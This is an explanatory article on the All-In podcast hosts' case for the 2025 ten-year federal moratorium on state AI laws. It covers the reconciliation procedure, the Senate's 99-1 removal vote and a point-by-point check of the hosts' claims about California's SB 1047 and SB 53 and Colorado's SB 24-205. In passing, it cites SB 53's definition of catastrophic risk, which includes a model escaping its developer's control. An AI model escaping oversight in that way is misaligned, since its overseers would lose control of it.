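# The All-In Podcast and the proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws

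## The podcast, the moratorium and the Senate vote

In 2025 Republicans in the US Congress tried to stop the states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. The House of Representatives passed the measure, known as the moratorium, on 22 May as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Some of the most widely heard arguments for the moratorium came from *All-In*, a podcast on business, technology and politics, whose hosts argued that fifty different sets of state rules would cripple the American AI industry. One host, David Sacks, was also the White House adviser on AI.

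*All-In* began in March 2020 and now has more than a million subscribers on YouTube. All four hosts are professional technology investors. Jason Calacanis, who leads the conversation, is an angel investor, which means he puts his own money into very young companies. Chamath Palihapitiya runs the investment firm Social Capital. David Friedberg founded the Climate Corporation, which Monsanto bought in 2013 for $1.1 billion. Sacks is a former chief operating officer of PayPal and a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. From January 2025 to March 2026 he was President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He kept appearing on the show during that time, which later led to a dispute over his investments. He remained influential after leaving the post. In September 2026, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump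 adviser on AI. That same month, Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, called the alliance between Silicon Valley and Trump's movement "remarkably durable".

Sacks supported the moratorium both as a podcast host and as a White House official. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) listed him among the moratorium's backers, along with Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, and described it as the top priority of large companies including Microsoft and Meta.

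### Why a rule about state law went into a budget bill

Federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Congress often does this by replacing the states' rules with a national one. The moratorium would have set the state rules aside without replacing them, which became one of the main complaints against it.

An ordinary bill to do this would have needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Reconciliation is a special procedure that allows a budget bill to pass the Senate by simple majority. However, the Byrd rule excludes provisions that do not affect the budget from reconciliation bills. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, explained that the rule also excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their policy purpose.

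A ban on enforcing state AI laws neither spends nor raises federal money, so the House drafters attached it to $500 million in funding for the Commerce Department to replace its old computer systems with commercial AI. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, described the ban as a guardrail "to protect the integrity of this project", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But a state law on biased hiring software has no obvious bearing on how the Commerce Department updates its own computers.

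Doubts about the procedure arose immediately, including among supporters of the ban. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told Fortune (2025) that "you can't have a patchwork of 50 states", but he was unsure whether the House text could pass under the Senate's rules. The Markup (2025) reported similar doubts, but added that Republicans might argue that limits on state law were essential to carrying out the $500 million plan.

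### What the House passed

The House passed the bill by one vote, 215 to 214, as Sullivan (2025) noted that day in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*. Section 43201(c) of the House version contained the moratorium. For ten years from enactment, it would have barred states, counties and cities from enforcing, though not from passing, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce.

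The third category, automated decision systems, made the provision much broader than a rule about chatbots. It covered any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that produced a score, classification or recommendation and so materially influenced or replaced a human decision. Credit scoring and software that ranks job applicants both fit that definition.

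The exemptions came in two groups. A state could go on enforcing any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. It could also keep a law that met three conditions:

- its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures such as licensing and procurement in a way that helped adoption;
- it imposed no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability or tax, for instance) unless federal law imposed that requirement or a general law applied it in the same way to comparable systems without AI;
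- it charged no fee or bond unless the charge was reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

The three conditions were joined by "and", so a law had to meet all of them. An ordinary consumer-protection statute meets the second because it treats a fraudulent chatbot like any other fraud, but on a literal reading it fails the first because it wasn't written to help companies deploy AI. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide from a free-market think tank, took the more generous view that general laws could still apply to AI if they applied equally to everything else. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, told The Markup that one exception could reasonably cover state privacy law too, but that relying on courts to agree was risky because the rest of the provision was so sweeping.

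The Markup cited a Stanford tally of 131 AI regulations that 43 states had enacted since 2016, and estimated that the moratorium could affect 20 California laws in force and 30 pending proposals. Some of the 131 regulations would presumably have been exempt.

### What the Senate put in its place

Ted Cruz of Texas, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had to rewrite the provision to get it past the Byrd rule. His committee's text of 5 June dropped the House version's direct ban. According to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025), it offered a new $500 million for AI infrastructure, but only to states that paused their AI rules. A state could in principle refuse the money and keep its laws.

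The central dispute of June was whether a state could really refuse. Cruz had placed the new money inside the existing Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, through which the federal government pays for internet connections in places that lack them. The Commerce Department had already committed BEAD's $42.45 billion to the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) pointed out that the committee's language would let the department take grants back from a state that did not comply with the moratorium. On that reading, a state that enforced an AI law could lose its whole broadband allocation.

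Axios (2025) reported that by 23 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether a provision fits the rules, had approved a text that called the measure a "temporary pause". Two days later Cruz published another revision. His side said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* that the $500 million programme was optional and would not affect a participating state's technology-neutral laws.

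Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she argued that the new $500 million, about 1.2 percent of the programme, was a means of putting conditions on all the rest. Her example was Utah, which had $317 million in BEAD money and a law requiring businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. Utah had not yet passed the money on to the companies that would lay the cables, and she read the text as freezing that money until the state certified that it would pause its AI rules, even if it wanted none of the new fund. A writer at Tech Policy Press argued that if Cruz meant to put conditions only on the new money, a cross-reference to that money would have been enough.

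The last version, which Cruz brought to the floor on 30 June, did contain the cross-reference. The Congressional Record (2025) prints the full text, which applied the pause only to states that took some of the new $500 million. That answers much of Cantwell's objection, but not all of it. If a state took any of the new money and then enforced a forbidden law, the department could reclaim "grant funds awarded" to it, and the clause did not limit the penalty to the state's share of the $500 million. If the new fund had been divided in the same proportions as the old one, Utah would have received a little under $4 million and put $317 million at risk by accepting it.

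### The objections and the compromise

By late June opposition to the moratorium was large, and much of it was Republican. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. More than 260 state lawmakers signed a single letter against it, according to MeriTalk. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, organised the 17 governors, a majority of all Republican governors. The Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed the moratorium.

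Among these groups, the governors mostly defended the right of states to legislate, whatever the subject, while others were worried about particular harms. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said had pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. In a letter to lawmakers quoted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025), she called the moratorium a licence to sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability".

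Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the most important senator in the dispute. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had long worked on children's safety online. On Sunday 29 June, she and Cruz announced a deal. The pause would last five years instead of ten, and the text now listed several kinds of law that could stay in force, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also changed the crucial "and" in the House version to "or", so a general law no longer had to promote AI to be exempt.

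But the entries on the new list appeared as examples of "generally applicable" law, which left it uncertain whether a statute aimed at AI in particular would qualify. They also had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", a phrase the amendment did not define. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws it was meant to save, and expected the burden test to cause a great deal of litigation. The House exemption for criminal penalties was also gone. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* was less critical, describing the same wording as an existing exemption for general laws with a few examples added. The critics' reading was more convincing, at least as far as Blackburn's purposes went, because a company facing the ELVIS Act could have argued both that the act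 was not generally applicable and that its burden on AI was undue or disproportionate, and Tennessee would have had to defeat both arguments.

### The collapse and the vote

The deal lasted about a day. Late on Monday 30 June Blackburn withdrew her support, telling Axios (2025) that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress could not block states from passing laws on children's safety and privacy online until it had passed its own. She joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole section.

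By then the Senate was deep into a "vote-a-rama", the long series of amendment votes held before a reconciliation bill passes. Cruz told the chamber that the compromise would have passed easily and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" the night before. He blamed its failure on outside interests, including China, California Governor Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader. Brown and O'Brien observed that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had fought it. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's deletion by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, because many of his colleagues would rather not vote on the matter at all.

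Blackburn asked for a recorded vote anyway. Shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July the Senate deleted the provision by 99 to 1. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep it. He opposed the wider bill and had announced two days earlier that he would not run again.

The 99–1 vote is a poor guide to what senators thought of preemption. Cruz voted to delete his own provision, as did Moreno, who had said in May that the country could not have a patchwork of 50 states. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the section was unlikely to survive, and voting for it would only have put a senator on record against child-safety groups and Republican governors. Deleting it also helped the rest of the bill by removing what the Daily Caller News Foundation called a major sticking point for some conservative Republicans.

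The Senate appears to have been almost evenly split a few hours earlier. The Democratic caucus had 47 votes, so it needed four Republicans for a majority of 51 to delete the provision. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, counted four Republican senators who had spoken against it from the beginning, including Blackburn. If she had stayed with Cruz and nobody else had moved, the vote would have been 50 to 50, and a tied amendment fails. (An amendment to remove a school voucher programme failed this way the same night.) This count is rough, because Susan Collins of Maine also sponsored an amendment to strike the section, and other Republicans may have kept their doubts to themselves. Still, one Republican's change of mind may have been enough to decide the matter.

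The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. The House approved it on 3 July and Trump signed it on 4 July. In the *All-In* episode of the same date, the hosts discussed the moratorium's defeat without Sacks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the loss of support within the majority party might deter Congress from trying again soon, but Guthrie said, "We're still gonna work it."

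## What the hosts said from May to July 2025, and the replies

On 31 May 2025, nine days after the House passed the moratorium, Sacks used the podcast to attack the people who campaign for AI regulation. He described who they were and why they wanted it because, he said, many Republicans did not realise where these ideas came from or who was paying for them. The show notes for the episode, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, linked to a Semafor report on opposition to Trump's budget bill from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The hosts talked about Anthropic at length and then spent more than 20 minutes on the bill, but nobody mentioned the moratorium in either discussion.

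### Sacks on the safety movement

Sacks was responding to a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within a few years. He accepted that job losses and an AI escaping human control were legitimate worries, but he thought campaigners were exaggerating both.

Sacks first pointed to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who funded Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that supported many AI safety groups. Sacks described these groups as fronts for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. He then noted that Holden Karnofsky, who had set up Open Philanthropy, was married to Amodei's sister, herself a co-founder of Anthropic, and that two officials who had worked on AI under President Biden, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, had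 since joined the company. He said the network's shared aim was "global compute governance", by which he meant national and then international control of the chips and data centres that AI needs.

Many of the ties are real. One was even closer than Sacks suggested, because he spoke of Karnofsky as still handing out Open Philanthropy's money when Karnofsky had left and gone to work at Anthropic. Twenty organisations with one funder are also not twenty independent voices. But Sacks gave much weaker evidence about the groups' aim. He told listeners that a quick search for "global compute governance" would show its main elements, then compared those elements with Biden's policies. That explains what the phrase means but doesn't show that all the groups wanted it.

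Even if they did, the moratorium concerned state laws, and a law like Tennessee's on imitated voices does nothing to bring about international control of chips. Moskovitz's grants also cannot explain why 17 Republican governors and the National Association of Evangelicals opposed the measure. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, a Republican and at the time a close ally of Trump, had voted for the House bill, but in early June she wrote that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had. Sacks's account left most of the opposition unexplained, though he had not claimed that the safety groups were behind all of it.

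### What Sacks said about the bill

Sacks described the budget bill's procedure in two different ways. On 31 May he responded to complaints that the bill left out the spending cuts proposed by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. He said that reconciliation could deal only with mandatory spending, such as Medicaid, which continues without an annual vote, so it was wrong to blame the bill for omitting the cuts. By that standard, the moratorium would have had no place in the bill either, because it was not a spending measure.

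Two weeks later, in All-In's *ICE Raids, LA Riots, Strong Economic Data, Politicized Fed, Iran War*, he gave a looser version, saying that the drafters had to come up with "a nexus to a budgetary issue". This better describes what the House had done with the Commerce Department's computers. He called the bill a rare chance to pass Trump's campaign promises without Democratic votes, and listed the tax cuts, border security, untaxed tips, oil drilling and a missile shield, but not the moratorium. His guest Tucker Carlson, the conservative broadcaster, complained in the same discussion that nobody could read a bill of that size or know what was in it, and Greene's experience with the moratorium supports him.

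### The episode after the defeat

The hosts first argued about the moratorium at length in the 4 July episode, *Big Beautiful Bill, Elon/Trump, Dollar Down Big, Harvard’s Money Problems, Figma IPO*, which they recorded before the House's final vote on the bill. Sacks was away, and the other three spent about eleven minutes on the subject.

Friedberg began by conceding that he believed in a federal republic in which states mostly govern themselves. He made an exception for AI because companies sell it across state and national borders over an open internet. If each state wrote its own rules on how to develop a model or what software a company could release, he said, it would be "practically impossible" for a company such as Google or OpenAI to serve customers nationally. He thought preemption was probably the best thing in the bill, and its loss was his biggest disappointment.

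"Practically impossible" is too strong as a general description of state regulation. All 50 states have their own laws on when a company must tell customers about a data breach, and national companies comply with them. Compliance costs money, but it is possible because a company can send a different notice to a customer in Ohio than to one in Texas.

Rules about how a company trains a model are harder to vary in this way. A developer trains a large model once, at great expense, and can't sensibly train another for each state. If two states made incompatible demands about training, the developer might have to stop offering the model in one of them. If one state's demands were merely stricter, they would in effect set the rule for the whole country. Friedberg's argument is therefore strong against state rules on model development. It is much weaker against requirements that a chatbot identify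 itself or that an employer check its hiring software for bias, which the moratorium also covered.

### A thousand bills and seventy laws

To show how large the patchwork was becoming, Calacanis cited the National Conference of State Legislatures' count of more than 1,000 AI bills filed in 2025. Friedberg added that states had passed about 70 AI laws to date, "if the numbers are right".

The first number measures legislators' interest in AI. It is a poor measure of what companies must do, because most bills filed in a state legislature never become law and many are near copies of one another. Friedberg's number is a better measure of that, but it depends heavily on what counts as an AI law. The Stanford tally of 131 was nearly twice as high.

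Both kinds of count also mix laws that have little in common. In 2025, North Dakota extended its stalking and harassment laws to people who use robots, and Oregon barred AI systems from using the title of nurse. Neither law requires much of AI developers. Montana's Right to Compute Act mostly limits the state government's power to restrict what people do with computers, though it also requires a risk policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. A tally of AI laws can therefore count an act that mostly limits regulation as part of the regulatory burden.

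Only a few of the state laws enacted by July 2025 put duties on the companies that build AI models. From January 2026, a California law would require developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Colorado's SB 24-205, which deals with discrimination in decisions such as lending and hiring, placed duties on both developers and the businesses that use their systems, but it had not yet taken effect. No state had a law in force that set safety requirements specifically for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. New York's legislature had passed a bill with such requirements in June, but the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it.

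In July 2025 the patchwork of state laws was mainly a forecast, so the number of bills isn't evidence that companies were already burdened. That doesn't make the argument for preemption wrong, because a supporter would want Congress to act before companies had rebuilt their products around conflicting laws.

### California's vetoed bill

Friedberg's main example of bad state legislation was SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Friedberg said the bill had used parameter counts to decide which models needed regulatory review, and he called this "such a naive assertion" so early in the technology's development. He also thought its drafters had assumed that all AI consisted of large language models, whereas he expected other kinds of models to control robots and cars soon.

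SB 1047 defined the models it covered by the amount and cost of the computing used to train them, not by their number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its final text applied to a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing. For anyone who trained such a model further, the thresholds were 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million.

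The two measures are related. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text,

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with a trillion parameters would cross the line of 10²⁶ after training on about 17 trillion tokens. But size alone does not determine the result. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters, which made it one of the biggest whose size was public in 2024, and Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it. That put it well under the threshold.

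The rest of Friedberg's description was also inaccurate. The bill's definition of AI included more than language models, so it would have covered a model for controlling robots that was expensive enough to train. Developers would have had to write and publish safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, but they would not have needed the state's approval before a release. The bill also let a state agency update the computing threshold starting in 2027.

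The complaint still has some merit. The amount of computing is at best a rough guide to risk, because a small model can be dangerous in the wrong setting and a huge one can be harmless. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he similarly objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone was using them for something risky.

The example doesn't support Friedberg's conclusion that regulators in Washington would know better. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already set the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations, for requiring developers of general models to report to the federal government.

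### State armies

Palihapitiya opposed state AI laws on national security grounds. He said that AI gives the United States its technological lead, that its economic lead depends on this, and that state legislation on AI therefore makes as little sense as states having "competitive armies". He also thought that 50 sets of rules would favour a few large companies over startups, an argument Sacks developed in October.

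The comparison with armies assumes that AI is mainly a contest between countries. Friedberg had questioned this on 31 May, when he asked Sacks who had won the industrial revolution. He argued that factories had spread and made people richer everywhere, and he expected the same of AI. Sacks replied that AI would also power the drones and robots of future armies, so governments would compete over it whatever the economic benefits. Military competition is a reason for federal control of military AI and chip exports, which the federal government already had, but it has little bearing on whether Illinois may regulate software that screens job applicants.

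Palihapitiya also did not mention a difference that weakens the analogy. The Constitution forbids states to keep troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress, but a national army defends them. The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws before Congress had passed federal ones to replace them.

He was more accommodating about particular laws. He said that child safety was a legitimate concern for many states, as was protecting musicians in Tennessee, and that Congress could have dealt with both in a federal framework. He described the Tennessee issue as copyright, which does not cover a performer's voice. No version of the moratorium contained federal rules on either subject. Even the compromise between Blackburn and Cruz only tried to exempt such state laws, leaving the matter to the states.

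### Abortion, cannabis and driverless cars

Calacanis mostly asked questions, and he said the argument for the states was not necessarily his own. He had earlier suggested that ten years might be too long, and he now compared AI with other subjects on which states set their own policies, beginning with abortion.

"This is nothing like abortion," Palihapitiya answered. He saw abortion as a personal matter on which no single rule suits everyone, and thought it reasonable that a woman could choose which state to go to. Calacanis replied that AI would affect individuals too, such as people whose creative work it used. Palihapitiya then pointed to medicines, where a state can't get around the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The example was odd, because the FDA is a federal regulator that must approve a drug before anyone may sell it, and the moratorium would have created no such regulator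 for AI. Calacanis had also mentioned cannabis, which many states allow even though it remains illegal nationally. The federal government has largely let them, which suggests that federal law is not always decisive.

His most useful example was the driverless car. Waymo's cars were already on the roads around Palo Alto, and several companies were operating in Austin. The question was whether the state or the city should have a say. Palihapitiya said he did not know the details well enough, but that it seemed to involve both levels of government. When Calacanis said that local authorities probably should have a voice, Palihapitiya didn't object, and said only that he did not think a city had "any idea how to regulate a model".

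This comes close to a sensible division, in which Washington sets the rules for building models and states keep some power over how people use them locally. The moratorium did not distinguish between building models and using them. The software that drives a car is an AI system, so the moratorium would have put state rules written specifically for driverless cars at risk, along with the rules on model development that worried Friedberg.

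### The missing federal standard

All three hosts said they wanted AI regulated at the federal level, or at least leaned that way. Friedberg wanted Congress to pass something that "forces AI regulation to be done at a federal level". The moratorium would have stopped most state regulation without requiring Congress to do anything, and this was the critics' main objection.

In *The New York Times* on 5 June, Amodei called a ten-year moratorium too blunt when AI was changing so quickly, and warned that without a plan for federal action the country would have neither state laws nor a national policy. He proposed a national rule requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test for serious risks and what they do about them, and said it should override state law once it existed. Blackburn, a conservative Republican, gave much the same reason when she abandoned the compromise,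 so the objection did not come only from the network Sacks described.

Supporters answered that Congress needed time. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had been arguing since 2024 for a "learning period" in which legislators could learn what AI does before regulating it. He discussed the moratorium's defeat with Helen Toner of Georgetown University on 2 July, in the first episode of *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025). The AI researcher Andrew Ng was also disappointed by the Senate's decision. In *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*, he accepted that AI needed some regulation but expected a "shifting patchwork" of state laws to hamper innovation and bring smaller benefits.

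The supporters had a precedent in a 1998 law, in which Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access and did not substitute a federal tax. That moratorium initially ran for three years, covered only taxes, and exempted states that already had such a tax. The AI moratorium was much longer and broader, and it would have suspended existing laws. Calacanis instead cited section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which he loosely described as making websites common carriers. Section 230 protects websites from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. It overrides conflicting state law, but it does so by setting a federal rule, which is what the critics were asking for.

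A pause gives Congress time but removes a reason to hurry. Companies that face 50 sets of state rules have a strong interest in a national law, but much less if the states can't enforce theirs until 2035. Some Republicans seem to have thought of federal legislation as a fallback. CSIS's *AI in the “Big Beautiful Bill” and Safety Concerns* noted in a correction that The Hill had paraphrased Representative Laurel Lee of Florida as saying that some of them were considering a separate bill in case the Senate removed the moratorium. Supporters could fairly reply that Congress is slow with or without such pressure. According to CSIS's *Trump Signs Mythos-Inspired Executive Order After Delay*, a federal AI framework released by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan was still a draft in June 2026.

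## The October 2025 episode on California's and Colorado's laws

The hosts returned to state AI laws on 3 October 2025, with Sacks back on the show, in the last part of the episode *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*. Newsom had signed SB 53, California's successor to the vetoed SB 1047, four days earlier. The hosts discussed state regulation for about 23 minutes and made their fullest case for preemption.

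Sacks thought the moratorium had failed partly because many Republicans were still angry with large technology companies for censoring conservatives during the pandemic, and would not vote for anything that seemed to help those companies. He argued that their refusal hurt their own side, because without a federal standard Democratic states would write the rules. His explanation does not account for the Republican governors' opposition.

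### SB 53 and the startup

Sacks fairly summarised SB 53 as requiring developers of frontier models to report on the risk of cyberattacks, biological threats and models acting on their own, and to tell the state about serious incidents. He said that if this were all, it would be red tape and "wouldn't be so bad". But each of the 50 states could set up its own reporting regime, with different deadlines and offices to report to, which he called "a trap for startups".

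Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a startup's duties depend first on whether it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run, so reaching that threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, or 28 times the revenue of a startup that takes in $5 million a year. Nearly all startups build on models that other companies have trained, and SB 53 doesn't require them to file anything. Fine-tuning someone else's large model doesn't appear to change this, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing that "the person has used".

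A few young companies raise billions of dollars before they sell much. If one of them trained a frontier model, it would have some duties, but far fewer than a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| | Frontier developer with $5 million in revenue | Frontier developer with more than $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| On releasing a model | Publish seven basic facts, such as its languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company | The same, plus summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
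| Safety framework | None | Publish one covering ten topics, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from using models internally | No regular report | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same |
| Whistleblowers | Tell the relevant staff their rights and don't retaliate | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
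| Maximum fine for reporting failures | None | $1 million per violation |

If all 50 states copied SB 53, the ordinary startup would still file nothing, and the unusual one could post the same seven facts for every state. States might not copy it exactly. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, described SB 53 as mirroring a bill that New York's legislature had approved, but the New York bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gave them 15 days. Sacks was right that such differences are a nuisance, but they mostly affect companies the size of Google and OpenAI, which can afford the lawyers. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, reported that AI companies were divided over SB 53, and that Anthropic supported it early but would have preferred a consistent federal approach.

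The California legislature had also made some allowance for the patchwork problem. State officials may let a company follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of California's, and the act does not apply where federal law preempts it. The act also preempts new city and county rules on the same subject.

Sacks had a better argument when he warned of "the camel's nose under the tent", meaning that one AI law would lead to more. He said that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, belonged to a group of legislators with 17 more AI bills to pass. SB 53 gives this worry some support, since the legislature wrote in it that smaller developers might also pose catastrophic risks one day and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's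 SB 53*. So far, though, California's rules for frontier models had become lighter. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

Calacanis thought the law was much stricter than it is. He compared it to Apple's App Store, where Apple must approve an app before anyone can download it, and said a company would have to "go to the government to release a new model". SB 53 does not require approval for a release. A developer must publish its report on its own website "before, or concurrently with" the release, and can include it in the technical document that large developers usually publish with a new model.

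He and Sacks also complained that the safety risks were nebulous. The statute is fairly specific about outcomes. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The statute is vaguer about how likely such an event must be, and each large developer sets its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous. Friedberg compared the law to making every factory, even those with no nuclear material, report on its risk of a nuclear explosion. But the threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes almost every company that makes or uses AI, so the comparison would be closer if only the very largest factories had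 to report.

### Colorado and the mortgage applicant

Sacks told listeners that Colorado showed where state regulation was heading. SB 24-205 dealt with what it called algorithmic discrimination, which he illustrated with a mortgage officer who never asks about race and considers only neutral criteria such as credit ratings and savings. If one racial group still received fewer loans, he said, the state could pursue both the lender and the developer of the AI model, even if the model's answer was truthful. He argued that developers could comply only by adding a "DEI layer" (for diversity, equity and inclusion) to stop models from giving such answers, which he described as a return to "woke AI."

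The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) supports parts of this. It counts lending as a "consequential decision" and classifies an AI system as high-risk if it makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in it. Both the developer and the lender then have duties. The act does not apply if the officer decides without AI.

It is harder to say whether the unequal result would be algorithmic discrimination, which the act defines as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. Sacks paraphrased "impact" as "disparate impact", which means a worse outcome for a protected group from a rule that does not mention that group. That paraphrase is reasonable, but he then treated any disparate impact as a violation. If "unlawful" applies to both "differential treatment" and "impact", as seems natural,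 the gap between racial groups is algorithmic discrimination only if it already breaks some other law.

American lending law had long recognised claims of disparate impact, but a lender could defend neutral criteria by showing a legitimate business need for them. The applicant could still win by identifying a less discriminatory method that would serve the lender equally well. Credit history helps to predict whether people repay, so a lender who uses it has a strong defence. When the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015, it warned that a statistical gap alone was not enough to prove discrimination. The wording of Colorado's law could have been clearer, and a later bill in the state's General Assembly would have redefined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law.

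Even for unlawful discrimination, the act did not make a developer automatically liable. It required "reasonable care" against known or reasonably foreseeable risks from the uses that the developer intended and had contracted for. A court would presume that a developer had taken such care if it:

- gave lenders documentation on the system's training data, limits and testing for bias;
- published a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks;
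- reported discrimination risks to the attorney general within 90 days of learning that the system had probably caused harm;
- followed any further rules that the attorney general made.

The attorney general could try to rebut the presumption, but a company still had another defence if it had found and fixed the problem through testing, user feedback or internal review and otherwise followed a recognised risk-management standard. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and violations were unfair trade practices, not crimes.

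Sacks's mortgage example was also awkward because two of the act's exemptions could apply to home loans. A bank complied automatically if its regulators already examined its AI under equivalent rules. The act also exempted systems developed or approved by companies overseen by the Federal Housing Finance Agency. These include Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose software assesses a large share of American mortgage applications. Neither exemption would have covered an independent mortgage company with its own scoring model.

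The act did not require developers to change a model's answers to equalise results between groups, but a cautious developer might have done so, since equal results would be the easiest protection against an investigation. The act's definition of discrimination also excluded the use of AI solely to widen a pool of applicants to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Ordinary chatbots were excluded from the high-risk category only if they had a usage policy forbidding "discriminatory or harmful" content. These provisions give Sacks's fear some basis, but they are much narrower than a general rule about what AI may say. The act's main duties concerned decisions about things like loans, jobs and housing.

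His argument about startups is much stronger against Colorado's act than it was against SB 53, where it was weak. Lenders and employers with fewer than 50 staff could avoid several of the duties, but the act had no such exemption for small developers. A five-person company selling software to rank job applicants would have had to write the same kinds of documents as a large company.

### What happened to the Colorado law

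SB 24-205 never took effect in its original form. Polis, a Democrat, had signed it with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin. An ACLU presentation listed two of its protections for companies among the law's weaknesses: the presumption of reasonable care and the defence for companies that fix their mistakes. In August 2025 Polis signed a delay of the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026, Government Technology reported.

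In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* counted six constitutional claims, mainly about free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explained the department's first argument, that liability for disparate impact would in effect force companies to discriminate by race and sex to even out results. The department also objected to the exception for promoting diversity. Sacks had made essentially the same argument on the podcast. The government's wording was also close to his when it accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", in a passage quoted by the law firm Proskauer.

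No court ruled on these claims before the legislature acted. Three days after the department's filing, according to LawFuel, a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement law, which had passed by 57 votes to 6 in the state House and 34 to 1 in the Senate.

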